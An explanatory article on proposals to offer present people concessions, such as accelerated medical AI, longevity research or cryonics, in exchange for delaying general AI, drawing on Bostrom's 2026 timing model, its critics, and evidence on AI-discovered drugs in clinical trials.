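# Concessions that could make a delay of general AI acceptable to people alive today

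## What is being traded, and between whom?

Concessions for delay are benefits that people who want general AI to arrive slowly could offer to people who would lose by waiting for it. The idea grew out of a disagreement over when such AI should arrive. Some writers want years or decades of extra safety work before anyone deploys AI that can match or outthink humans, because a failure could kill everyone and prevent any future generations. Others want it soon, because it might cure cancer, dementia and perhaps old age itself while they and their parents are still alive. Past a certain point, each further year of delay helps the first group but harms the second. A few writers, most of them on internet forums, have suggested that the first group could offer the second something other than earlier AI.

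### Terms

General AI, which many writers call AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. One such system could plan a drug trial and argue a tax case, whereas a chess program can only play chess. The term also covers the superintelligence that may follow.

Launch is the moment when someone deploys general AI at scale. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) acknowledges that there may never be a single such moment, but he expects reasoning about a single date to carry over to messier cases. Pace is how soon launch comes. A government that could choose only between a launch in 2030 and one in 2045 would have a policy about pace alone.

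On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only because of its effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child make things worse for no one, however happy the child would have been. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, including effects on whether future people get to live at all. A longtermist might spend a fortune today to make human extinction in the year 3000 slightly less likely. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Dawn, 2022) describes a stronger version, in which a longtermist believes that most moral value lies in the future.

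Present people are everyone alive today, whatever moral view they hold. That includes longtermists, so a longtermist who wins a long delay also lowers her own odds of living to see general AI launched.

### Why the two views part over delay

Longtermists often take their sense of scale from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom first estimated how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He put about ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the stars forgoes more than ten trillion lives. If simulated minds running on star-powered computers count as well, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

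Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than haste, although these numbers alone favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would forfeit those billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. This conclusion holds for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible sum of well-being no matter who enjoys it.

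The conclusion assumes that a person's welfare counts in full even when a great many other people are already happy, and that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom thought that both assumptions could be relaxed considerably without changing the conclusion, and that many people who are not utilitarians should therefore accept it too. The use of "astronomical waste" has since shifted. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase, writers who cite it in support of longtermism usually mean the loss from a failed future, not the loss from a delayed one.

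Bostrom's 2003 article asked what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody alive at the time could live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He called that a large disaster, but one similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. The answer changes if some of those people might survive into such a future, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1 per cent. They would gain enormously, unless a catastrophe killed everyone or they died of old age first. On this view, Bostrom wrote, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", and he thought its holders should therefore emphasise speed.

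Suppose someone has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and a successful launch would cure whatever was going to kill her. If a year of delay for safety work lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone by one percentage point, that roughly offsets her added risk of dying before it. She would therefore accept about one year of delay for each point of risk removed, whereas a total utilitarian would accept more than ten million years. Someone older or sicker would accept less than a year.

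Both views, then, can favour some delay. While safety work is reducing the risk quickly, waiting helps present people too. The conflict begins when another year of work would save fewer of them than would die during that year. From then on, present people do better with a launch, but longtermists want to keep waiting as long as the risk is still falling noticeably. In the simplest version of Bostrom's 2026 model, the best wait for existing people is typically under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He counts 170,000 deaths a day without superintelligence, or about 62 million a year. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient, the disease will do so if untreated, and a better surgeon may become available if the patient lives long enough.

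Few people hold either view purely. A reader of the 2026 paper objected that ordinary people also want happy lives for their children and want the world not to end, and that a count of life-years misses this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not claim that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he studied it as one component of a more plausible mixed view. He opens the forum version of the paper with a similar caution, explaining that he had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations but dropped that half for length. Mixed views matter a good deal for any bargain. A grandmother who already wants the world to go on for her grandchildren's sake may need only a modest inducement to accept a longer wait, whereas someone who cares only about her own survival would accept it only if she lost almost nothing by it.

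### What a concession is

Suppose a city wants to build an airport and the people who live near the site object. They can negotiate over the number of flights, but each flight the city gains is one more the residents have to hear. The city can also pay for soundproof windows or offer to buy the houses under the flight path. If a quiet bedroom is worth more to a family than the windows cost the city, a deal with windows and more flights can leave both sides better off than any deal on flights alone.

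A concession, or side payment, is something other than the launch date that present people receive in return for accepting a delay. A delay together with one or more concessions makes a package. Philosophers call exchanges between people with different moral views "moral trade". This trade has a chance because longtermists and present people value delay so differently. A longtermist who thinks a percentage point of safety is worth ten million years of delay should be willing to give up a great deal for a useful decade of it, while present people need only enough to make up for what they lose by waiting that decade.

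The airport comparison fails on one point. The city can compensate a family for sleep lost because their soundproof windows arrived late, but nobody can compensate a person who died during the delay. Most concessions therefore have to arrive early and reach the old and the ill, who lose most by waiting, whereas a healthy 25-year-old will probably live to see the launch anyway.

Longtermists could offer five kinds of concession:

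- They could back AI built for biology and medicine, and help its results reach patients sooner, while general AI waits.
- They could put more money into research on ageing, so that death rates fall during the delay.
- They could pay for preservation, which means storing the brain or body of a dying person so that future medicine might revive them.
- They could support giving everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces, so that people live better in the meantime.
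- They could fund safety work that runs alongside AI development and lowers the risk of launch without moving its date.

The safety work compensates nobody for waiting. It belongs with the others because it shortens the wait that longtermists need to ask for.

### Where the proposal comes from

*Longevity research as AI X-risk intervention* (DirectedEvolution, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an early statement of the bargain. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) DirectedEvolution grants that rushing is a sound strategy for AI builders who care mainly about living people, above all family and friends. If AI goes badly, those people lose a few decades of life, and if it goes well, they might gain centuries. If longtermists can't argue such builders out of their values, they could instead "placate" them by making human-led longevity research succeed first. Once life expectancy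 was rising by more than a year every year, builders would have far more life to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from hurrying, so they would turn to safety out of self-interest.

DirectedEvolution did not claim to be certain of this and listed several objections. The same reasoning might equally support cancer research or any other medical research. Nobody had asked AI researchers what they want, and they may care more about discovery, wealth or professional achievement than about a longer life. Longer careers might also do more for the field that makes AI more powerful, which is larger and probably somewhat older than the field that tries to make it safe. The most serious limit is time, since the author thought longevity research would probably not help if general AI is on track to arrive within ten years.

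Forum readers disputed the claim that AI researchers are motivated by a wish to escape death. One asked how many of them really are, and pointed out that a programmer in his fifties who ignores warnings about AI would simply get more productive years. When another writer made a similar proposal on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been debated, a commenter replied that there was no evidence that the wish to defeat ageing drives the AI race. The writer conceded the point but added that people rarely speak openly about such wishes. The version of the bargain aimed at AI builders depends on this claim, which its defenders have supported mostly with anecdotes about well-known technologists.

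A later LessWrong post addressed a wider audience of politicians and anyone else with a say over whether AI development pauses. Its author had once considered enthusiasm for life extension dangerous, because people who believe that death is terrible, that technology can defeat it and that superintelligence offers the best chance of doing so in time have strong reason to hurry. The author had since come to think that the same enthusiasm might help a pause in two ways. Real progress against ageing would give decision-makers more time and a larger personal stake in the future. Campaigners could also exempt medical and life-extension research from the pause, which might win support that a plain pause would not. The author acknowledged that nobody can guarantee that medical AI research will contribute nothing to general AI, and that the offer persuades only people who believe that today's methods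 and narrow AI (AI built for particular tasks) could produce serious anti-ageing treatments. The post presented the exemption as a risk that might be worth taking if it made a pause much more likely.

By mid-February, Clark (2026) had covered Bostrom's 2026 paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The paper is narrower than the headline, since it considers only the interests of existing people and often recommends a short pause before full deployment. In a comment to readers, Bostrom added that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would lengthen the timeline that is best for existing people.

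If fewer people die in each year of waiting, or if some of the dead can come back, then a longer wait for safety does less harm to people alive today, and their own interests favour waiting longer. This version does not depend on what AI builders secretly want. Bostrom was addressing readers trying to work out the best timing, and he did not suggest buying off the AI companies. He was not especially hopeful about either remedy. He thought there was a fair chance that existing cryonics methods already work, but almost nobody signs up. People would accept longevity medicine more readily, but technical progress had been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

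He also named a danger that better medicine would not remove. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order during the wait could kill people alive today or ruin their lives, even if humanity later recovered. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

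## How much do present people lose when general AI is delayed?

How large a concession needs to be depends on how much its recipients would lose from the delay. Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to estimate this loss, which he measures in expected years of life. He begins with a cruder choice, between launching general AI immediately and never launching it.

### Launch now or never

He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left without general AI, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With general AI, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At a constant 0.07 per cent, people could expect to live about 1/0.0007 more years, or roughly 1,400.

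The figure is an average. Some people would die in an accident next year and others would live for several thousand years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* quotes him calling 1,200 to 1,400 years a conservative lower bound, and notes that neither he nor his paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long. The number comes from life tables and the assumption that ageing can be cured.

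Suppose an immediate launch of general AI has a probability x of killing everyone. The average person could then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, compared with 40 without general AI. Launching gives more expected years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If general AI raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

On the given assumptions, launching general AI raises life expectancy up to a risk of 97 per cent. Some readers took 97 per cent to be a risk that Bostrom finds acceptable, but he replied that this reading could be highly misleading. The calculation leaves out who gains and who loses, and it counts a person's thousandth extra year as worth as much as their first.

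One critic's objection starts from a footnote in the paper that lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity killed. On that reading, a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second launch an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

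Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes match. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians object to. Both points are reasons to reject the lottery, but neither explains why a gamble that could leave no survivors would be better. The critic's example shows that a total of expected life-years leaves out something most people care about, though it does not show that Bostrom got the arithmetic wrong.

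### Choosing a date

The more realistic question is when to launch. In the timing model, everyone has the same mortality rate before launch, m0, which is 1/40 or 2.5 per cent a year. After a successful launch it drops to m1, which is 1/1,400. The launch risk is p0 today, and each year of safety work removes a fraction g of whatever risk is left. Written as a continuous rate, that is r = −ln(1 − g), so after t years the risk has fallen to p0·e^(−r·t). The expected years of life if launch comes at time t are:

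E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first part is the life an average person gets during the wait. The second part is the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it succeeds.

To find the best date, set the slope of E(t) to zero. After cancelling the common terms, this leaves

p0·e^(−r·t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

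The left side is the launch risk at time t. The right side is a fixed level that does not depend on how risky launch is today. Present people therefore do best by waiting until the risk has fallen to that level and then launching, or by launching at once if the risk is already below it. Solving for t gives the preferred delay:

preferred delay = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

The result depends almost entirely on the risks of dying during the wait and dying in a launch that goes wrong. An extra year of ordinary life also favours waiting, but it adds very little compared with 1,400 years.

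If the launch risk is 20 per cent today and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, then r is about 0.105 and the risk level at which to launch is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 per cent. The risk falls to that level in about 0.7 years, or eight months. Launching then gives 1,121 expected years of life, compared with 1,120 from launching today.

A ten-year delay would bring the risk down to 7 per cent, but in the model only 78 per cent of people would live to see the launch. The average person's expected total would fall to 1,023 years, about 98 years (9 per cent) fewer than without the delay. The loss would be about 27 years for a five-year delay and about 277 for a twenty-year delay.

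The preferred delay, in years, changes a good deal with the two inputs:

| Launch risk today | 5% of risk removed a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

In the 20 per cent row, the preferred delay rises and then falls as safety work speeds up. When safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and when it is very fast, a short delay is enough to finish it.

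If people could expect to live a million years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the preferred delay in the 20 per cent case would drop only from 0.7 years to 0.4. One reader called 1,400 arbitrary and said a million would make the model favour immediate launch in all but extreme cases, which the formula does not support. If a successful launch left people with only 60 years to live, compared with 40 otherwise, they would do best to wait almost eleven years. The preferred delay therefore depends much more on whether general AI could cure ageing at all than on how long people would live afterwards.

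### Discounting, caution and a late pause

Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions, starting with the assumption that a year of life counts equally whenever it comes. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, the distant centuries lose value while the danger of dying soon stays the same, so the preferred delay in the 20 per cent case grows from 0.7 years to about 2.6.

He also allows for life being better after launch. If it is twice as good, the best launch date in this case moves back to today, even with the 3 per cent discount. But with these settings, even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching at a risk above about 34 per cent, because a short wait would still improve people's odds of reaching it.

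The third change accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom models this with a standard curve from health economics, in which each added year is worth a little less than the one before. At his middle setting, with the discount and the better life still included, the preferred delay in the 20 per cent case is about one year. None of these changes moves the preferred delay in this case by more than two or three years.

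The timing of safety work can matter more. Before general AI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects safety research to then advance very rapidly for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and slow down for a long time as the easier problems run out.

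Suppose that safety work removes half of a 20 per cent risk in the first year after the system is ready, and 10 per cent a year after that. A one-year pause as soon as the system is ready raises expected life from 1,120 years to about 1,230. A one-year pause once the slower rate applies would add less than a year. In many of his scenarios, present people would do best by reaching general AI faster than now expected and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. Longtermists who want a delay would therefore need to offer the smallest concessions just before deployment, since present people already want some delay then.

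### The human cost of caution

The journalist Kelsey Piper, while favouring caution, has written about the same loss. Amid calls for a moratorium on AI development, a man had asked what people with dying relatives were supposed to do in the meantime. Piper replied that about 150,000 people die each day, and that five million families a year bury a child under five. Tens of thousands of top researchers now work on medicine, and AI that could do their jobs might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. She argued that someone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 at today's pace should think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

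One writer's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted AI development to go more slowly, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. A reader wrote that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying and had come to the same conclusion.

Other readers doubted that the benefits would come so soon. Scientists designed the Covid vaccines quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them took far longer. Another reader pointed out that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases and still don't reach people who can't pay for them. If general AI ran into the same obstacles, some of the people whom the models count as saved by an early launch would die anyway, so present people would lose less from a delay than the models estimate.

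Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, compared the deaths that would occur during a pause with the risk the pause would remove. In his example, AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a ten-year pause halves it, sparing each person a 1 per cent risk. Around 68 million people would die in each of those ten years, or 680 million in all, which is about 8.3 per cent of everyone now alive. If AI-driven medicine could have saved them, present people would lose far more from the pause than they gained. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would leave present people worse off, since about 1.7 per cent of them would die during it.

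Barnett's opponent in that exchange agreed that pausing would be a bad deal if future lives counted for nothing and the pause reduced risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a larger reduction. He was in his mid-twenties and thought his chance of dying in the next twenty years was low. Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45, and asked whether he cared about any older relatives.

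### Who would die during the wait?

Bostrom's model puts too many deaths in the early years. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but makes a teenager as likely to die next year as a pensioner. At that rate, 22 per cent of present people would die in a ten-year wait, whereas Barnett's figure is 8.3 per cent. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in his model.

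For a ten-year delay, the correction turns the loss into a gain. In the 20 per cent case, if 8.3 per cent of people die during the wait instead of 22 per cent, launching after ten years gives the average person about 1,204 expected years, 84 more than launching today. The preferred delay rises from eight months to roughly nine or ten years. The 98-year loss better describes people with about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, who in a rich country are in their early seventies.

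People gain from the delay on average, but outcomes vary widely. A healthy 25-year-old has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying within ten years, and the delay cuts her launch risk from 20 per cent to 7 per cent, so she gains about 180 expected years. For someone with ten years left to live, the delay reduces expected life from 1,120 years to about 485. An immediate launch would be best for that person unless the launch risk were above 48 per cent.

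Bostrom adds poverty and misery to age and illness as reasons to want an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off moves the best launch date earlier still. He rejects the view that someone who reaches seventy has had a full life and loses little by dying then, which would favour waiting. One of his reasons is that the hardships of old age may explain why extra years seem to be worth so little. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of the hospital patients, all aged 80 and over, would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

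LessWrong users separately disputed whether a delay harms the people who die waiting. A supporter of acceleration said that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people. An opponent replied that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure. He argued that a factory that causes cancer harms people, while someone who slows research only fails to help them. The supporter answered that a government that blocks research by force is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating.

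The opponent then conceded that people who die do suffer a harm, but he blamed the disease and not the regulator. Bostrom's paper mostly uses the word "costs" for the effects of waiting, which leaves the question of blame open. The answer doesn't change the number of years at stake, but it affects how a concession looks. If delay wrongs people, the concession is compensation they are owed. If delay is a failure to help them, the concession is closer to something offered in exchange for their support.

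### What the life-years leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the restriction of Bostrom's paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who finds his conclusions reckless by saying that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström described this as a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He also held Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other.

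Häggström also complained that the paper measures well-being instead of what people want. He wrote that ordinary people, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not say 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. They would more likely question the sanity of whoever asked. Finally, he thought a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and the paper never mentions consent.

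Bostrom answered similar points from readers on LessWrong. He said that the patient in the surgery comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help her make it. He also admitted that people might well quote the paper out of context. The paper states that its analysis does not imply any particular policy, but a sentence in its abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting" without specifying whose interests it means. Häggström's complaint about presentation is fair. But his demand for consent also applies to delay, since people who would die during a long delay have not agreed to it.

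The model leaves out people's concern for their children and for the survival of the world. Bostrom suspects that family concerns roughly cancel out, since some old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and some young people would hurry for their parents' sake. Häggström objected that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations.

According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, when Steven Levy of *Wired* raised the second concern, Bostrom replied that the paper is only about what would be best for people who already exist.

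Another critic on LessWrong thought that question hardly worth asking. He compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't care whom he kills to save himself, and said that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. He added that governments plan for nuclear waste and the climate far beyond the lives of today's voters. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on benefits for the current population, and often leave debts to the next generation. The critic agreed that people don't care about the future as much as the present, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

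Even modest concern for the future greatly delays the best launch date. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With Bostrom's mortality rate and a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent, such people would accept a wait of nearly eleven years instead of eight months. By the end of that longer wait, the launch risk would have dropped to about 6 per cent.

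### When would present people need no concession?

A ten-year delay needs no concessions if it already leaves present people better off than the alternative. The launch risk needed for that depends heavily on what the alternative is. On Bostrom's mortality rate, with safety work removing 10 per cent of the risk each year, ten years is the best possible wait only if the launch risk today is about 53 per cent. If the alternative is an immediate launch, a ten-year delay is better for present people when that risk is above about 30 per cent, or above about 11 per cent with Barnett's count of deaths.

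Experts disagree about that last figure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the median forecast of human extinction at about 5 per cent, but reports that 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as the permanent loss of human control. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from people who have worked at the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

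These forecasts only roughly approximate the model's launch risk, which is the chance of disaster if general AI were deployed today, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same delay. If the risk is 5 per cent, the average person loses about 60 expected years from a ten-year wait on Barnett's count of deaths, and 250 on Bostrom's mortality rate. If the risk is 50 per cent, the average person gains more than 200 expected years by waiting instead of launching immediately, even on Bostrom's rate. Two people who care only about those now alive could therefore disagree about whether longtermists owe present people anything, simply because they disagree about the risk.

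They could also disagree about safety progress, which nobody has measured. If safety work removed only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, ten years of work would lower a 20 per cent risk to about 18 per cent. The average person would then lose about 60 years by waiting, even on Barnett's lower count.

These calculations all assume that the delay ends on time. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent, or that successive decision-makers, neither very old nor very ill, might each find reasons to wait a little longer. In his model, a delay that never ended would leave the average person with 40 more years of life instead of 1,121. A credible promise of an end date would therefore be worth a great deal to present people.

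## Can medical AI be sped up while general AI waits?

Many people who want general AI soon want it for medicine, so faster medicine is the most direct concession longtermists could offer them during a delay. Narrow medical AI is software trained for particular biological or clinical tasks, such as finding tumours in a scan or predicting how tightly a molecule will grip a protein. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has built one such system, IsoDDE, which can't do general work such as planning a clinical trial or arguing a tax case. Dubach (2026) reports that IsoDDE solved half of the hardest cases in a test of predicting how drug molecules sit inside proteins, while the earlier AlphaFold 3 solved 23 per cent.

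Offering faster medical AI has value only if the AI brings treatments to patients sooner. Developing it also must not speed up general AI, or the concession would undermine the delay that longtermists want.

### From target to patient

Drug research usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity drives a disease. Researchers look for one by comparing diseased and healthy tissue, and AI can search gene-activity data and published papers for likely targets much faster than people can. Chemists then need a compound that changes what the target does without harming anything else. Traditionally they make and test thousands, but AI can propose and score compounds so that chemists make only the most promising.

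So far AI has saved the most time in early drug development. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports taking an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for clinical trials, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years. Insilico's average is self-reported and necessarily leaves out projects that never produced a molecule.

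Animal tests come next. AI can predict some toxic effects and weed out bad compounds beforehand, but researchers still have to dose the animals and wait. The results often fail to carry over to people, and a model trained on animal data will have the same problem. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents and found that 20 per cent led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Of the 83 drugs that reached human trials and could be traced afterwards, regulators approved three as new drugs for the injury studied in the animals.

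Human trials have three phases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which summarises information from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator then reviews the evidence, and the company has to make the drug in quantity and to a consistent standard.

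Most drugs fail during clinical development. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the dataset covers 10,954 programmes, each for one drug and one disease. The table combines Norstella's success rates with the FDA's typical durations for the stages.

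| Stage | Usual length | Share that pass | Does AI shorten it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2.5 to 5 years | no reliable figure | Yes, to about 1 to 1.5 years |
| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | low | A little |
| Phase I | several months | 47% | No, but more compounds may pass |
| Phase II | several months to 2 years | 28% | Not so far |
| Phase III | 1 to 4 years | 55% | Not so far |
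| Regulatory review | 6 to 10 months | 92% | Barely |
| Manufacture at scale | overlaps with late trials | no reliable figure | A little |

Multiplying the four percentages gives a 6.7 per cent chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market. Other methods give higher figures. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual industry benchmark as 10 per cent.

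The three phases in the table add up to less than seven years, but clinical development as a whole takes longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports 8.9 years for 2024 and 10 years for 2025. Much of the difference is time between trials, when companies analyse results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next study.

Suppose longtermists and present people agree to delay general AI for ten years, and a company starts looking for a drug on the first day. Without AI, it would need around four years to find a molecule and another ten to take it through trials. With AI, finding the molecule might take only 18 months, but the drug would still be in trials when general AI launched. The medicines that reach patients during the wait will therefore mostly be ones already being tested, and AI can help much less with those.

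### What trials of AI-designed drugs have found

The strongest piece of evidence is a trial of rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. About five million people have the disease, and they survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial. Existing drugs slow the scarring but can't stop it.

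Insilico used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK that promotes scarring, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to candidate took about 18 months, and describes a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported a Phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with about 18 in each group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients stayed on their usual medicines throughout.

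The trial mainly tested safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. The doctors also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs in one breath. That amount rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose, 60 mg, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

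With 18 people in a group, those averages are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 60 mg group runs from a gain of about 11 millilitres to a gain of about 186, which overlaps with the placebo group's interval, from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the drug works, though it is good evidence that AI can produce a drug worth testing further.

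Rentosertib still has to be shown to work in a larger trial. Xu and colleagues, quoted on the blog of the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, cautioned that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as other drugs, and that none had yet got through Phase III. Even if a Phase III trial of rentosertib began at once and took the shortest time in the table, approval would be unlikely before 2028.

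The best-known figures on how AI-discovered drugs fare in trials come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, which Jayanth introduces in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* The analysis covered companies built around AI, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives its total as 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had finished Phase I passed. That is 88 per cent, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. With only 24 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 96 per cent. AIAIAI.FYI points out that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

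Researchers at IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, dealt with some of these problems by checking which small drug companies had really used AI and comparing their programmes with those of similar companies that had not (Roland 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). In the latest three-year window, 75 per cent of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II. Too few programmes had completed Phase III for a comparison, and Roland warns that the AI group is small.

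Whether AI drugs appear to do better in Phase II depends heavily on what they are compared with. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a 40 per cent success rate for AI-focused companies against 29 per cent for the industry, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45 per cent against 29. But the cancer review compares the same 40 per cent with an older historical average and finds no difference. BioSpace adds that the AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials, so a single result could move the rate by as much as ten points. IQVIA's comparison of similar companies is the most trustworthy of these, and it found no gain.

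Drugs developed with AI may do well in Phase I but no better than usual in Phase II because the two phases test different things, which is a plausible explanation. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, which AI is good at designing, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on understanding the disease. The review also reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Some of the Phase I advantage may therefore come from choosing easier projects.

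Using IQVIA's 75 per cent in the multiplication above raises a new drug's overall chance of approval from 6.7 to about 10.6 per cent. If that rate held up, companies would get around 60 per cent more medicines from the same number of candidates. Yet even if every drug passed Phase I, only about 14 per cent would reach the market. Doubling the success rate in Phase II would achieve nearly as much, but nobody has yet shown that AI can do that.

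Individual failures fit this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an early AI-designed compound that its developers dropped after Phase I although it looked safe. Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

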